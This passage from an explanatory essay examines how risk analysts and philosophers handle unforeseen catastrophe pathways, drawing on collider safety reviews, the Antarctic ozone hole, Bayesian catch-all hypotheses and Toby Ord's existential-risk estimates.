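Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the bias by considering when planets form. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, when there had been less time for a catastrophe. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. By then, as Ord and colleagues point out, RHIC had been running for five years, justified by a report with this gap. In their 2008 discussion of vacuum bubbles,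 Ellis and colleagues still argued from the continued existence of the universe without mentioning the problem. The LHC's safe record since 2009 has the same weakness as evidence, at least for any disaster that would kill everyone quickly.

### How much a flaw would matter

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would then have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If only one in 10,000 such arguments had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster if this one was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without a further argument.

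Many physicists would reply that finding a mistake in a safety report does not make the collider dangerous. Ord and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the probability as raise it. They answer that when the reported probability is nearly zero, almost any other value is higher. Their answer gives the direction of the correction but little information about its size. In their first example, if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a trillion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would stay at about the report's figure of one in a billion.

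The chance of disaster given a flaw should be roughly what a sensible person would believe without the report. For the Bravo bomb, that person would already have expected an explosion of several megatons, and one missing reaction was enough to double it. For the LHC, a flaw would lead to disaster only if it coincided with new physics that nobody has worked out consistently. A figure far below 0.15 percent seems defensible for the LHC, though it is a judgment about physics that the formula cannot supply.

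The two guesses must also refer to the same kind of flaw. Error rates from journals and hospitals include many mistakes that don't affect anything important. Ord and colleagues made one when they described the Bravo error as overlooking the "decay" of lithium-7, although in the usual account a neutron breaks the nucleus apart. If 1 in 100 arguments contains a mistake but only 1 in 100 mistakes affects the conclusion, the relevant rate is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the chance of disaster after a serious mistake by 1 in 100 instead would overstate the risk a hundredfold. The observer selection problem was a real flaw in an important argument, but the estimated risk was still tiny after it was corrected.

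Another objection is that applying the formula would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and any argument that it won't might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Kaplan and Garrick made a similar argument about the "other" row for reactors, but it works better for pencils, because neither dropping a pencil nor holding on to it is new. For a collider, someone has to judge whether a proposed mechanism is plausible enough to make one choice riskier than the other, since otherwise anyone could block an experiment by inventing a disaster.

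*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) connects this worry to "Pascal's mugging", in which a large enough threat outweighs any improbability. The paper compares warnings about AI with those before the Challenger accident. It sets the worry aside for AI, arguing that the probabilities people claim in that case are far from tiny.

Ord and colleagues accept that their formula also applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in their example would then be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

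### When a second argument helps

Rechecking an argument can make a flaw less likely, but a separate argument for the same conclusion can give much more assurance. The benefit depends on the arguments failing independently. If two arguments rely on the same false theory, both fail, and adding a third that relies on it doesn't help.

The case against danger from black holes at the LHC used several arguments, each covering the possibility that the previous one was wrong. Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation. If it doesn't evaporate, it should keep its electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would then have stopped the black holes made by cosmic rays. The white dwarf argument adds the most, because it provides a bound even if black holes neither evaporate nor stay charged.

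The earlier steps share an assumption, which makes the safety case stronger. To be dangerous and yet to have escaped notice on Earth, a black hole would have to lose its charge but not evaporate through Hawking radiation. Ellis and colleagues explain that the two processes rely on very similar principles, so if one doesn't work, the other probably doesn't either. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Hawking radiation does not exist. If black holes would lose their charge regardless, the chance of a stable, neutral one is also 1 in 1,000. If they would keep their charge in 99 out of 100 cases where Hawking radiation does not exist, the chance drops to 1 in 100,000.

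Usually the effect goes the other way. In 2003 Kent warned against treating the theoretical arguments about strangelets as independent of the bounds from the Moon or supernovae. The bounds needed theory to predict how fast strangelets would move and how long they would last, so a surprise in the theory could undermine both. The people checking a paper may also include someone who wrote it. Mangano, who wrote the white dwarf paper with Giddings, was one of the LHC review group's five members, four of whom worked at CERN. The group's conclusion may well be right, but its endorsement of the paper was not an independent check.

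Ord and colleagues recommend that other people reproduce the calculations, and that a "red" team argue that the danger is real against a "blue" team that tries to assess it objectively. Kent had in effect taken on the red team's role at RHIC, and Busza and colleagues revised their report in response. They no longer claimed that the bounds from the Moon were reassuring enough, and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reauthorize the experiment on the basis of the revised report. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original.

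## The ozone hole and the probability of a mechanism nobody has stated

Like the reviewers of the colliders, the atmospheric chemists of the 1970s had identified specific dangers. They knew that certain industrial gases could destroy ozone, and they had calculated how much would be lost. Their forecasts were far too low because their models left out the reactions that later did the most damage. Even a chemist who suspected that the models were missing a reaction would have struggled to say how probable that was, or what evidence should change the probability.

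### A loss in the wrong place

Ozone in the stratosphere, about 10 to 50 kilometers up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living cells. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Chemists modeled this as a set of reactions between gases. Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014), in *The Antarctic ozone hole*, explain that most of the chlorine was expected to end up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not react with ozone.

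In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their Halley station had dropped by about 30 percent. The table compares what they and others found with what scientists had expected.

| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | 5–9% of the world's ozone in 100 years (US National Academy of Sciences, 1982) | About 30% of October ozone over Halley by 1985 |
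| When instruments could detect it | Not for a decade or longer | By 1985 |
| Height of the main loss | Around 40 km | Around 16–20 km |
| Reactions responsible | Between gases | On the particles of polar clouds |

The two percentages in the first row measure different things, since one is a global average after a century and the other is for one place in one month. Accounts of the Antarctic loss also differ. A member of the 1986 expedition, writing in Nautilus, puts it at 50 percent. But no study had predicted that chlorine would affect the lower stratosphere over Antarctica at all, according to Bhartia and McPeters (2018) in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. They write that scientists expected the global average to fall by about 1 percent per decade.

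Explaining the ozone hole took two discoveries. In winter the Antarctic stratosphere cools below −80 °C, and thin clouds form in it. The two supposedly harmless compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into chlorine atoms in spring. This did not fully explain the hole, because the known cycle by which chlorine destroys ozone also needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce when the sun is so low. Chemists then found a second cycle that works without them. Together these reactions destroy 1 to 2 percent of the ozone per day from late August, and by early October almost none is left between 16 and 20 kilometers.

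Antarctic expeditions had reported the clouds around the beginning of the 20th century, so the main ingredients were known, but nobody had connected them. Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, when two other explanations were still credible: that ozone-poor air was rising from below, and that the loss followed the solar cycle. Measurements from aircraft in 1987 showed that chlorine was the cause. That year, while scientists were still debating the cause, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. The limits reduced both the losses from the cloud reactions and the smaller losses that the older models had forecast.

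### The readings NASA supposedly threw away

A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. In the popular version, its software deleted the low readings as impossible, and NASA found the hole only when it rechecked the data after Farman's paper. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a school text, still gives this version.

Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, corrected the story in a letter printed in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). The software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong but kept it. (A layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick, at standard temperature and pressure, is 100 units.) In mid-1984, when the team processed the data for October 1983, it noticed a sudden increase in flags. It compared the readings with those from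 a ground station at the South Pole, which were about 300 units, a normal value. The South Pole readings were wrong because the operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

The team eventually decided that its own data were sound, and in December 1984 it submitted a summary for a conference the following August. Farman's paper appeared between the submission and the conference. McPeters traced the myth to a colleague who had not been working on the ozone data and gave a wrong answer on a television program.

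Farman remembered it differently, complaining in an interview that NASA had flagged most of the October data and nobody was looking at it. A reader quoted the interview below Gavin's (2017) article, *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* The December 1984 summary is good evidence for NASA's version. Gavin blames poor communication more than overconfident software. Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin had written to NASA about low readings in October 1983, but his letter went to a center that did not manage the satellite instruments.

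The software did contain a list of possibilities, however. It worked out each reading by comparing it with 21 standard ozone profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process anything far outside that range. The scientists also had a short list of explanations: either ozone was roughly at the level the models predicted, or the instrument was faulty. Since the first explanation made such readings almost impossible, it was reasonable to conclude that the instrument was faulty.

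### The missing term in Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. To find it, we take every hypothesis, multiply its probability by the probability it gives the evidence, and add up the results:

P(E) = P(E|H₁)P(H₁) + … + P(E|H_N)P(H_N) + P(E|C)P(C)

C is the catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is something other than H₁ to H_N. The calculation fails because we cannot work out P(E|C), the probability of the evidence if C is true. We can work out this probability for a stated hypothesis because it predicts something. But C covers every hypothesis nobody has stated, including some that would make the evidence almost certain and others that would rule it out. P(E|C) is an average over all of them, and we cannot take an average over things we cannot list. P(E)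 depends on P(E|C) and is in the denominator for every hypothesis, so we cannot calculate the probability of any hypothesis given the evidence, even one we understand well.

The NASA readings show how much depends on the missing number. Suppose the scientists had started with an 85 percent probability that ozone was close to the forecasts, 5 percent for a faulty instrument, and 10 percent for anything else. Suppose also that a fault had a 1 in 10 chance of producing readings like these, and ozone close to the forecasts only a 1 in 100,000 chance. (All these numbers are invented.)

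| Chance of such readings if "something else" is true | Probability of a fault afterward | Probability of "something else" afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all left out | 99.8% | – |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 in 2 | 9% | 91% |

The same readings could leave the scientists almost certain that the instrument was broken or fairly sure that something unknown was happening to the atmosphere, depending on which row they used. In 1984 they didn't know enough to choose between the rows.

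Kaplan and Garrick could update their "other" row on an accident-free record because the probability of such a record depends only on how often unlisted accidents happen, whatever their mechanism. For most evidence about unknown pathways, the probability also depends on the mechanism. For example, if a team searches for further pathways and finds none, we need to know how likely the search was to miss a pathway that existed, and that depends on what the pathway is.

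### Holding some probability in reserve

Leaving out the catch-all amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability from zero, so someone who leaves it out cannot learn that the list was wrong, whatever the evidence. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony therefore proposed that scientists always include a catch-all as a sign of an open mind, though he advised against giving it a number.

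The philosopher John Earman later described how such a reserve would work. When someone thinks of a new theory, we "shave off" part of the catch-all's probability and give it to that theory, leaving the probabilities of the older theories unchanged. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) reports his worry that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares. If the reserve starts at 10 percent and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 5 percent and the tenth about 1 in 10,000. This is the wrong pattern for a list of hazards, because nine surprises are good evidence that the list was poor, and a tenth should therefore get a higher probability than the first did.

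A reserve also does not supply the missing term. Analysts would like to reduce the reserve after a search finds nothing, but they cannot calculate by how much without an estimate of how often such a search misses something. The economists Grant and Quiggin have suggested basing the catch-all's probability on how often a person has been surprised before. An industry could collect that evidence, although past surprises may be a poor guide to a new technology. Some writers on human extinction publish a figure for unforeseen risks based on their own judgment.

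### Comparing only the stated hypotheses

Wenmackers and Romeijn follow Shimony's advice and leave the probability of the catch-all unspecified, an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. They note that the unknown term cancels out when we compare two stated hypotheses. In every row of the table above, a faulty instrument is about 590 times as probable as ozone close to the forecasts. A scientist can therefore keep updating the odds between stated hypotheses, as long as she remembers that these odds don't show how probable the unstated ones are.

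Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which makes a careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as a careful one, if both started out equal. But five positives are very unlikely even in a careless kitchen, so she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives all three hypotheses equal starting weights, the same five results make contaminated strips 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

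Unlike the inspector, who came to suspect her equipment, the NASA team suspected its equipment first and then had to consider a real change in the atmosphere. We can do the same calculation for the satellite. Suppose somebody states a new hypothesis, that Antarctica is losing a large part of its ozone every spring, and gives it a starting weight of 2, taken from the 10 held by the catch-all. If the hypothesis is true, readings below 180 units are quite likely, say 1 in 2.

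| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Chance of the readings | Probability on the old list | Probability on the new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty instrument | 5 | 1 in 10 | 99.8% | 33% |
| Ozone close to the forecasts | 85 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Large real loss | 2 | 1 in 2 | – | 67% |

To get the last column, we multiply each weight by the chance next to it, which gives 0.5, 0.00085 and 1, and divide each product by the sum of all three. The odds between the two old hypotheses are still about 590 to 1, but the probability of a fault has fallen from near-certainty to one in three without any new data.

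The result depends on the new hypothesis's starting weight, which somebody has to choose after seeing the evidence. With a weight of 0.2 instead of 2, the probability of a real loss would be only 17 percent. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) identifies a related weakness in the method of Wenmackers and Romeijn. An ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the truth will approach it as evidence builds up, but their method loses that guarantee because people can keep adding false hypotheses made to fit the data they already have. The paper offers a stricter version that restores a form of the guarantee.

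A more basic limit is that every percentage in the last two columns assumes that the truth is on the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn openly accept this, and it does little harm to a scientist choosing between theories. But a risk analyst wants to know the probability that the list is missing something, which the method, by design, does not provide. A search that finds no further pathway does not change the relative odds of the listed ones.

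### When a new possibility changes the old odds

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a similar rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When people become aware of new possibilities, they should keep the odds between the old ones. If A and B are two old possibilities that cannot both be true, and P⁺ is the probability after the discovery, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

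The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption to narrow this down.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that keeping the old odds is often wrong. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and he becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for him, which he had not considered. This new idea makes "they are just good friends" more probable relative to "they are having an affair", though both were already on his list.

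Steele and Stefánsson find that a weaker rule, which applies only within the old possibilities, fails too. Under this rule, if the man supposes that there is no party, his odds should be what they were before. The rule fails because some discoveries divide the old possibilities instead of adding to them. In another example, a filmgoer is unsure whether a cinema will show a thriller or a comedy. She then realizes that foreign films also differ in how hard their language is. She thinks the owner would choose something simple and associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. She has not added a third kind of film, so there is no separate set of old possibilities in which to keep her odds fixed.

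Common-cause failures work in the same way. Suppose an analyst assumes that two pumps fail independently, each once in 1,000 demands. Only one pump failing is then about 2,000 times as likely as both failing. If the analyst later realizes that a flood could disable both once in 100,000 demands, the ratio drops to about 180. Both outcomes were already on the list, so reverse Bayesianism would have kept the ratio at 2,000.

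Defenders of the rule could reply that in such cases a discovery first leaves the odds unchanged, and ordinary learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing separate prompts the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process in two, but differently. He argues that we need an account of how a discovery changes the set of possibilities before we can say what should happen to their probabilities. Schipper (2025) shows that even slight doubt about one's original probabilities can change the old odds.

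Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule holds only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. An analyst who finds a new pathway should therefore reconsider the whole list before adding the pathway to it. Reverse Bayesianism applies only once something new turns up, so it gives no guidance when the search finds nothing. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all makes sense to the person who holds it, because defining "everything else" would require some grasp of the full set of possibilities, including those the person cannot describe.

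### Measuring surprise instead of probability

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle thought the trouble came from using probabilities at all. Probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so each new possibility has to take its share from something else. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that risk analysts should adopt Shackle's alternative, which is to ask how surprised we would be if an outcome happened instead of how probable it is. Zero surprise means we know of nothing that would prevent the outcome, and the top of the scale means we consider it impossible.

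Several rival outcomes can all have a potential surprise of zero, and so can the "residual hypothesis", Shackle's name for the catch-all. Adding a new possibility therefore does not make the others more surprising. In 1984 a scientist could have said that neither a faulty instrument nor some unknown process would surprise her, without having to divide 100 percent probability between the two.

Shackle's system describes ignorance more honestly, but it is hard to use for the sums that a risk analysis needs. It treats "at least one of these happens" as exactly as surprising as the least surprising item on the list, so small risks never accumulate. If a hundred independent hazards each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 percent. If they each have the same degree of surprise instead, "at least one happens" has that same degree. We also cannot subtract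 a degree of surprise from a regulator's limit to see how much room is left for pathways nobody has listed.

Potential surprise gives a clearer answer about a search that finds nothing. The residual's potential surprise stays at zero unless the search gives a positive reason to think further pathways are impossible. Running out of ideas is not such a reason, but an argument from physics could be one for some pathways, such as the argument that every large release from a reactor requires melted fuel.

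Another of Shackle's reasons for distrusting complete lists was that some possibilities do not exist until somebody acts. Derbyshire gives the example of banks, which respond to each new regulation by looking for ways around it, so the risk reappears elsewhere in a different form. Even the most thorough search before the regulation could not have found all of these forms.

### Unconceived alternatives

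How often a search misses something is partly a historical question. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have a poor record. His argument has two premises:

- Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time just as well and that later scientists accepted.
- Scientists today are not different enough from their predecessors to expect a better record.

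Stanford concludes that our own fundamental theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has thought of. One of his cases is Darwin's theory of inheritance, which supposed that a parent's organs send tiny particles to its eggs or sperm. According to Stanford, Darwin failed to conceive that parent and child might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material.

Critics of the second premise argue that there are far more scientists now, with better instruments and quicker ways to share ideas, and that a whole community may think of things one great theorist missed. Stanford answers that grants and peer review have made science more conservative, so fewer people explore unusual ideas. The historical record also does not give a failure rate, because historians notice the cases in which an alternative turned up, and nobody has counted the theories for which none did.

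The ozone case supports Stanford's first premise only in part. A large community of atmospheric chemists failed for 11 years to consider an alternative that the evidence allowed. But Stanford is concerned with fundamental theories, and the ozone hole overturned no fundamental theory of chemistry. The modelers had left out some reactions, as the Castle Bravo designers had. This makes the case more troubling for risk analysis, because a danger can be missing from the list even when the underlying science is secure.

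### The no-alternatives argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, set out to show when a failed search for alternatives supports a theory. They had in mind theories that are hard to test directly. The argument needs roughly these premises:

- The fewer alternatives there are, the more likely the theory is to be right.
- The fewer alternatives there are, the more likely scientists are to find none.
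- A failed search bears on the theory only through what it tells us about the number of alternatives.
- Nobody is already certain how many alternatives there are.
- The number of alternatives does not depend on how difficult the problem is.

If all five hold, failing to find an alternative makes the theory more probable. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version that does not need the fifth.

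The theorem says that the probability goes up, but it does not say by how much. For a list of pathways, "the theory" is the claim that nothing is missing. If m is the chance that a search would find nothing although a further pathway exists, then

odds that nothing is missing, after the search = odds before it / m

| Probability beforehand that nothing is missing | Chance that the search misses what is there (m) | Probability after finding nothing |
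|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 51% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% |

Only the first row is reassuring. The philosopher Tushar Menon objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the argument has a significant effect only if people assign implausible starting probabilities to the number of alternatives. The last two rows illustrate this objection. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful field of research. That reply is harder to use for a new technology, which has no long record of successful predictions.

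Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because someone who believes that only observations can support a theory would not accept its premises. This matters less for lists of hazards, because few engineers would deny that a thorough search is some evidence that a list is complete.

The other difficulty is that a search may find nothing either because nothing is missing or because the missing pathways are hard to find. Suppose we start with a 50 percent chance that nothing is missing, and think pathways of this kind are equally likely to be easy to find (m is 10 percent) or hard to find (m is 95 percent). After the search finds nothing, the probability that nothing is missing rises to 66 percent, but the probability that such pathways are hard to find rises too, to 64 percent. A second search by the same methods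 that finds nothing will therefore raise our confidence that nothing is missing by less than the first did.

Stanford and Dawid's group disagree less than it seems, because both arguments depend on m. The argument from Dawid's group requires m to be below 100 percent, and Stanford's history suggests that it is often only slightly below. The ozone case suggests that m also depends on what the searchers have to explain. Chemists worked on chlorine for 11 years without considering the polar clouds, but proposed the right reactions about a year after Farman published his measurements. A team looking for pathways to a catastrophe usually has no such anomaly to explain, and may not get one before the catastrophe happens.

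Analysts could try to estimate m by hiding a known pathway from a team and seeing whether the team finds it. Chemists could have run such a test in 1980 with reactions they already understood. But a good score would not have shown that the team could find the reactions on the clouds, because nobody setting the test knew about them.

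## Toby Ord's probability for unforeseen risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave unforeseen risks of human origin a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years. By existential catastrophe he means the loss of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a collapse or dystopia from which people never recover. Ord is also one of the three Oxford researchers who argued that the figure in a safety report should allow for a flaw in the argument behind it. The philosopher John Leslie once compared unknown dangers to humanity with the ozone hole. In a passage that a reader quotes below Michael Dickens's *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020), Leslie warned of "something-we-know-not-what" that would result from new technology and come as a nasty surprise.

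### The table in *The Precipice*

Ord's figures are his own judgments. The last column shows how much each contributes to their sum.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next 100 years | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Under 0.001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Under 0.001% |
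| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 18% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 53% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 18% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 11% |

The rows add up to 19 percent, while Ord's total is one in six, or about 17 percent. Rounding could explain the difference. His total assumes that people will respond to these dangers. If they kept mostly ignoring them, he would put it at about one in three.

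Ord rates unforeseen risks as high as engineered pandemics, a third as high as AI, and 33 times as high as nuclear war or climate change. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, explains that the separate "other" row covers five dangers Ord can name: dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. They average 0.4 percent each, so Ord must think at least one of them is several times as dangerous as nuclear war.

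Ord's probability for unforeseen risks is about a fifth of the combined probability of the other risks in his table. For a new rocket built under time pressure, Benjamin and colleagues recommended adding a margin of two to four times the known risk. That ratio can't be applied to Ord's table, since adding four times the known risk would bring the total to 78 percent. The margin was also meant for probabilistic risk assessments, which add up the probabilities of specific accident sequences. Ord judged each hazard as a whole, so his figure for AI already includes some allowance for ways AI could go wrong that nobody has described.

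### Ord's grounds for 1 in 30

Ord argues mainly from history that leading scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI. Physicists had not yet discovered fission, nobody had built an electronic computer, and genetic engineering was more than 30 years away. A few scientists had suggested that burning coal might warm the planet, but the idea had little support until the 1960s. By Ord's figures, these four risks make up 86 percent of the existential risk he can now name.

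If today's list were anywhere near as incomplete as one made by scientists in 1930, Ord's 1 in 30 would be far too low. But the comparison is a little unfair to those scientists, because Ord's figures are for the century after 2020, and most of the danger he sees from AI and engineered pandemics lies beyond the period they would have been asked about.

In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord used this history to explain why his figure was not lower, but said he had "less ability to defend" why it was not higher. Arden Koehler suggested that a century is a short time for new dangers to appear. Ord agreed and added that humanity may start to manage risks better, which would reduce risks from all causes, including unidentified ones. Robert Wiblin pointed out that the table already covers computing, the life sciences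 and physics, and asked what was left. The table's coverage of these fields is only mildly reassuring, because scientists in 1930 also knew about physics and would still have failed to foresee the atomic bomb.

Another explanation Dickens considers is that recently discovered risks look worse because people know less about them. Asteroids might seem a likely cause of extinction to someone who knew how violent an impact would be but not how rarely large ones happen. If estimates for AI and engineered pandemics would also fall with better knowledge, extrapolating from them exaggerates undiscovered risks. Dickens is not persuaded, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. But that evidence supports concern about nuclear war, which Ord puts at only 1 in 1,000, and has little bearing on AI and engineered pandemics, his two largest named risks.

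The only other published figure Dickens found is from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1 percent chance over 100 years. Ord's figure is 33 times as high. Relative to the other risks each report quantified, excluding AI, Ord's figure is lower. It is about 60 percent of their sum, while Pamlin and Armstrong's is more than three times theirs. Ord wrote in his table's caption that each estimate could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. For unforeseen risks, that gives a range of about 1 to 10 percent, which is still above Pamlin and Armstrong's figure. Aird thought a factor of 3 was surprisingly precise for this subject.

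Ord returned to his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers, saying none had "moved that far", and did not discuss unforeseen risks. A later podcast page from The Generalist still gives his total risk estimate as roughly one in six.

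The talk shows how much the scenario behind an estimate can change while the number stays the same. Ord's book had concentrated on AI agents that pursue goals of their own. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which he said were not inherently agents, so the scenario no longer applied directly. He expected people to build agents out of them, and left his estimate for AI at about 1 in 10.

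### Why natural risks need no such row

The table has no row for unforeseen natural risks, because humanity's long survival limits how large they can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated the limit with the reasoning used earlier for the Shuttle's 24 safe flights. If natural causes have a constant chance μ of ending humanity in any year, the probability of surviving for t years is

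P(survival) = e^(−μt)

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. To find the rate at which surviving that long would have had only a 1 in 10 chance, we solve

e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, so μ = 2.303 / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115

or about 1 in 87,000 per year. A higher rate is possible, but humanity would have had to be luckier. The table adds a much stricter test and longer records.

| Record of survival | Rate that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Rate that gives a 1 in a million chance |
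|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, from Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 per year | 1 in 14,000 per year |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, from Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 137,000 per year | 1 in 23,000 per year |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 per year | 1 in 140,000 per year |

Over a century, the limit in the second column is about 1 in 870 for the shortest record and 1 in 8,700 for the longest. As with the Shuttle, the limit covers hazards that nobody has named. Ord's three rows for asteroids, volcanoes and stars add up to about 1 in 10,000, so under the longest record's limit, anything he missed could add only a little to that total.

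Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that correcting for observer selection would less than double the limits unless early humans had almost no chance of developing science quickly. They also checked the limits against evidence without this bias. The highest typical extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year, well below the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year based on 200,000 years of survival. By one estimate, volcanoes eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material about once every 17,000 years. That is more frequent than the limit, but most eruptions of that size probably do not threaten the whole species.

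The bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the same calculation gives a limit of 2.303 / 81, or about 1 in 35 per year. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century would be 94 percent, so the record rules out almost nothing. A technology that nobody has invented has no record from which to calculate a limit.

Some risks are partly natural and partly new. For example, air travel could spread a disease that would once have died out in one region. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that such a disease could have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction only if modern conditions had made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous as the natural limit allows, or 870 times on the tightest limit. They also mention that a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and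 retaliate.

### Sorting risks by hazard or by what fails

Ord's table has rows for asteroids and for nuclear war, but an analyst working on either might leave out an asteroid impact that starts a war. Such combinations are easy to miss in a list of hazards. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed sorting scenarios by three other features: which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or contain it. Critical systems range from the cells in people's bodies to ecosystems and the institutions that supply food and power.

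A fungus that killed wheat, rice and maize and spread in shipments of seed might belong under pandemics in Ord's table, but people who study pandemics mostly think about human disease. It might also count as environmental damage, where the usual worries are resource shortages and the loss of species. An analyst who started from the food system and asked what could ruin harvests on every continent would have a much better chance of finding it. The analyst would also think of volcanic ash, smoke from burning cities and dust from an asteroid impact, all of which block sunlight. One precaution, such as a way to produce food without much sun, could protect against several of these hazards, as well as some that are not on the list.

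Someone who looks for catastrophes by asking which systems could break down can overlook those in which the systems keep working. For example, a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might keep the harvests, hospitals and power stations running. Ord counts permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe and lists it by name among his "other" risks.

Starting the search from what fails resembles the Reactor Safety Study's argument from melted fuel, but the end point is harder to define. *Extinction of the human species*, citing Avin and colleagues, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. This requirement rules out many disasters as sole causes of extinction. It doesn't help identify causes of a dystopia, and it leaves far more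 possible causes of extinction than there are ways for a reactor core to overheat.

Dickens tried to write a complete classification and gave up after about a dozen categories. They included molecules that disable the machinery of cells and a worldwide loss of the desire to have children. He decided the categories were too vague to explain where a danger would come from, and that a useful classification would be too long to manage.

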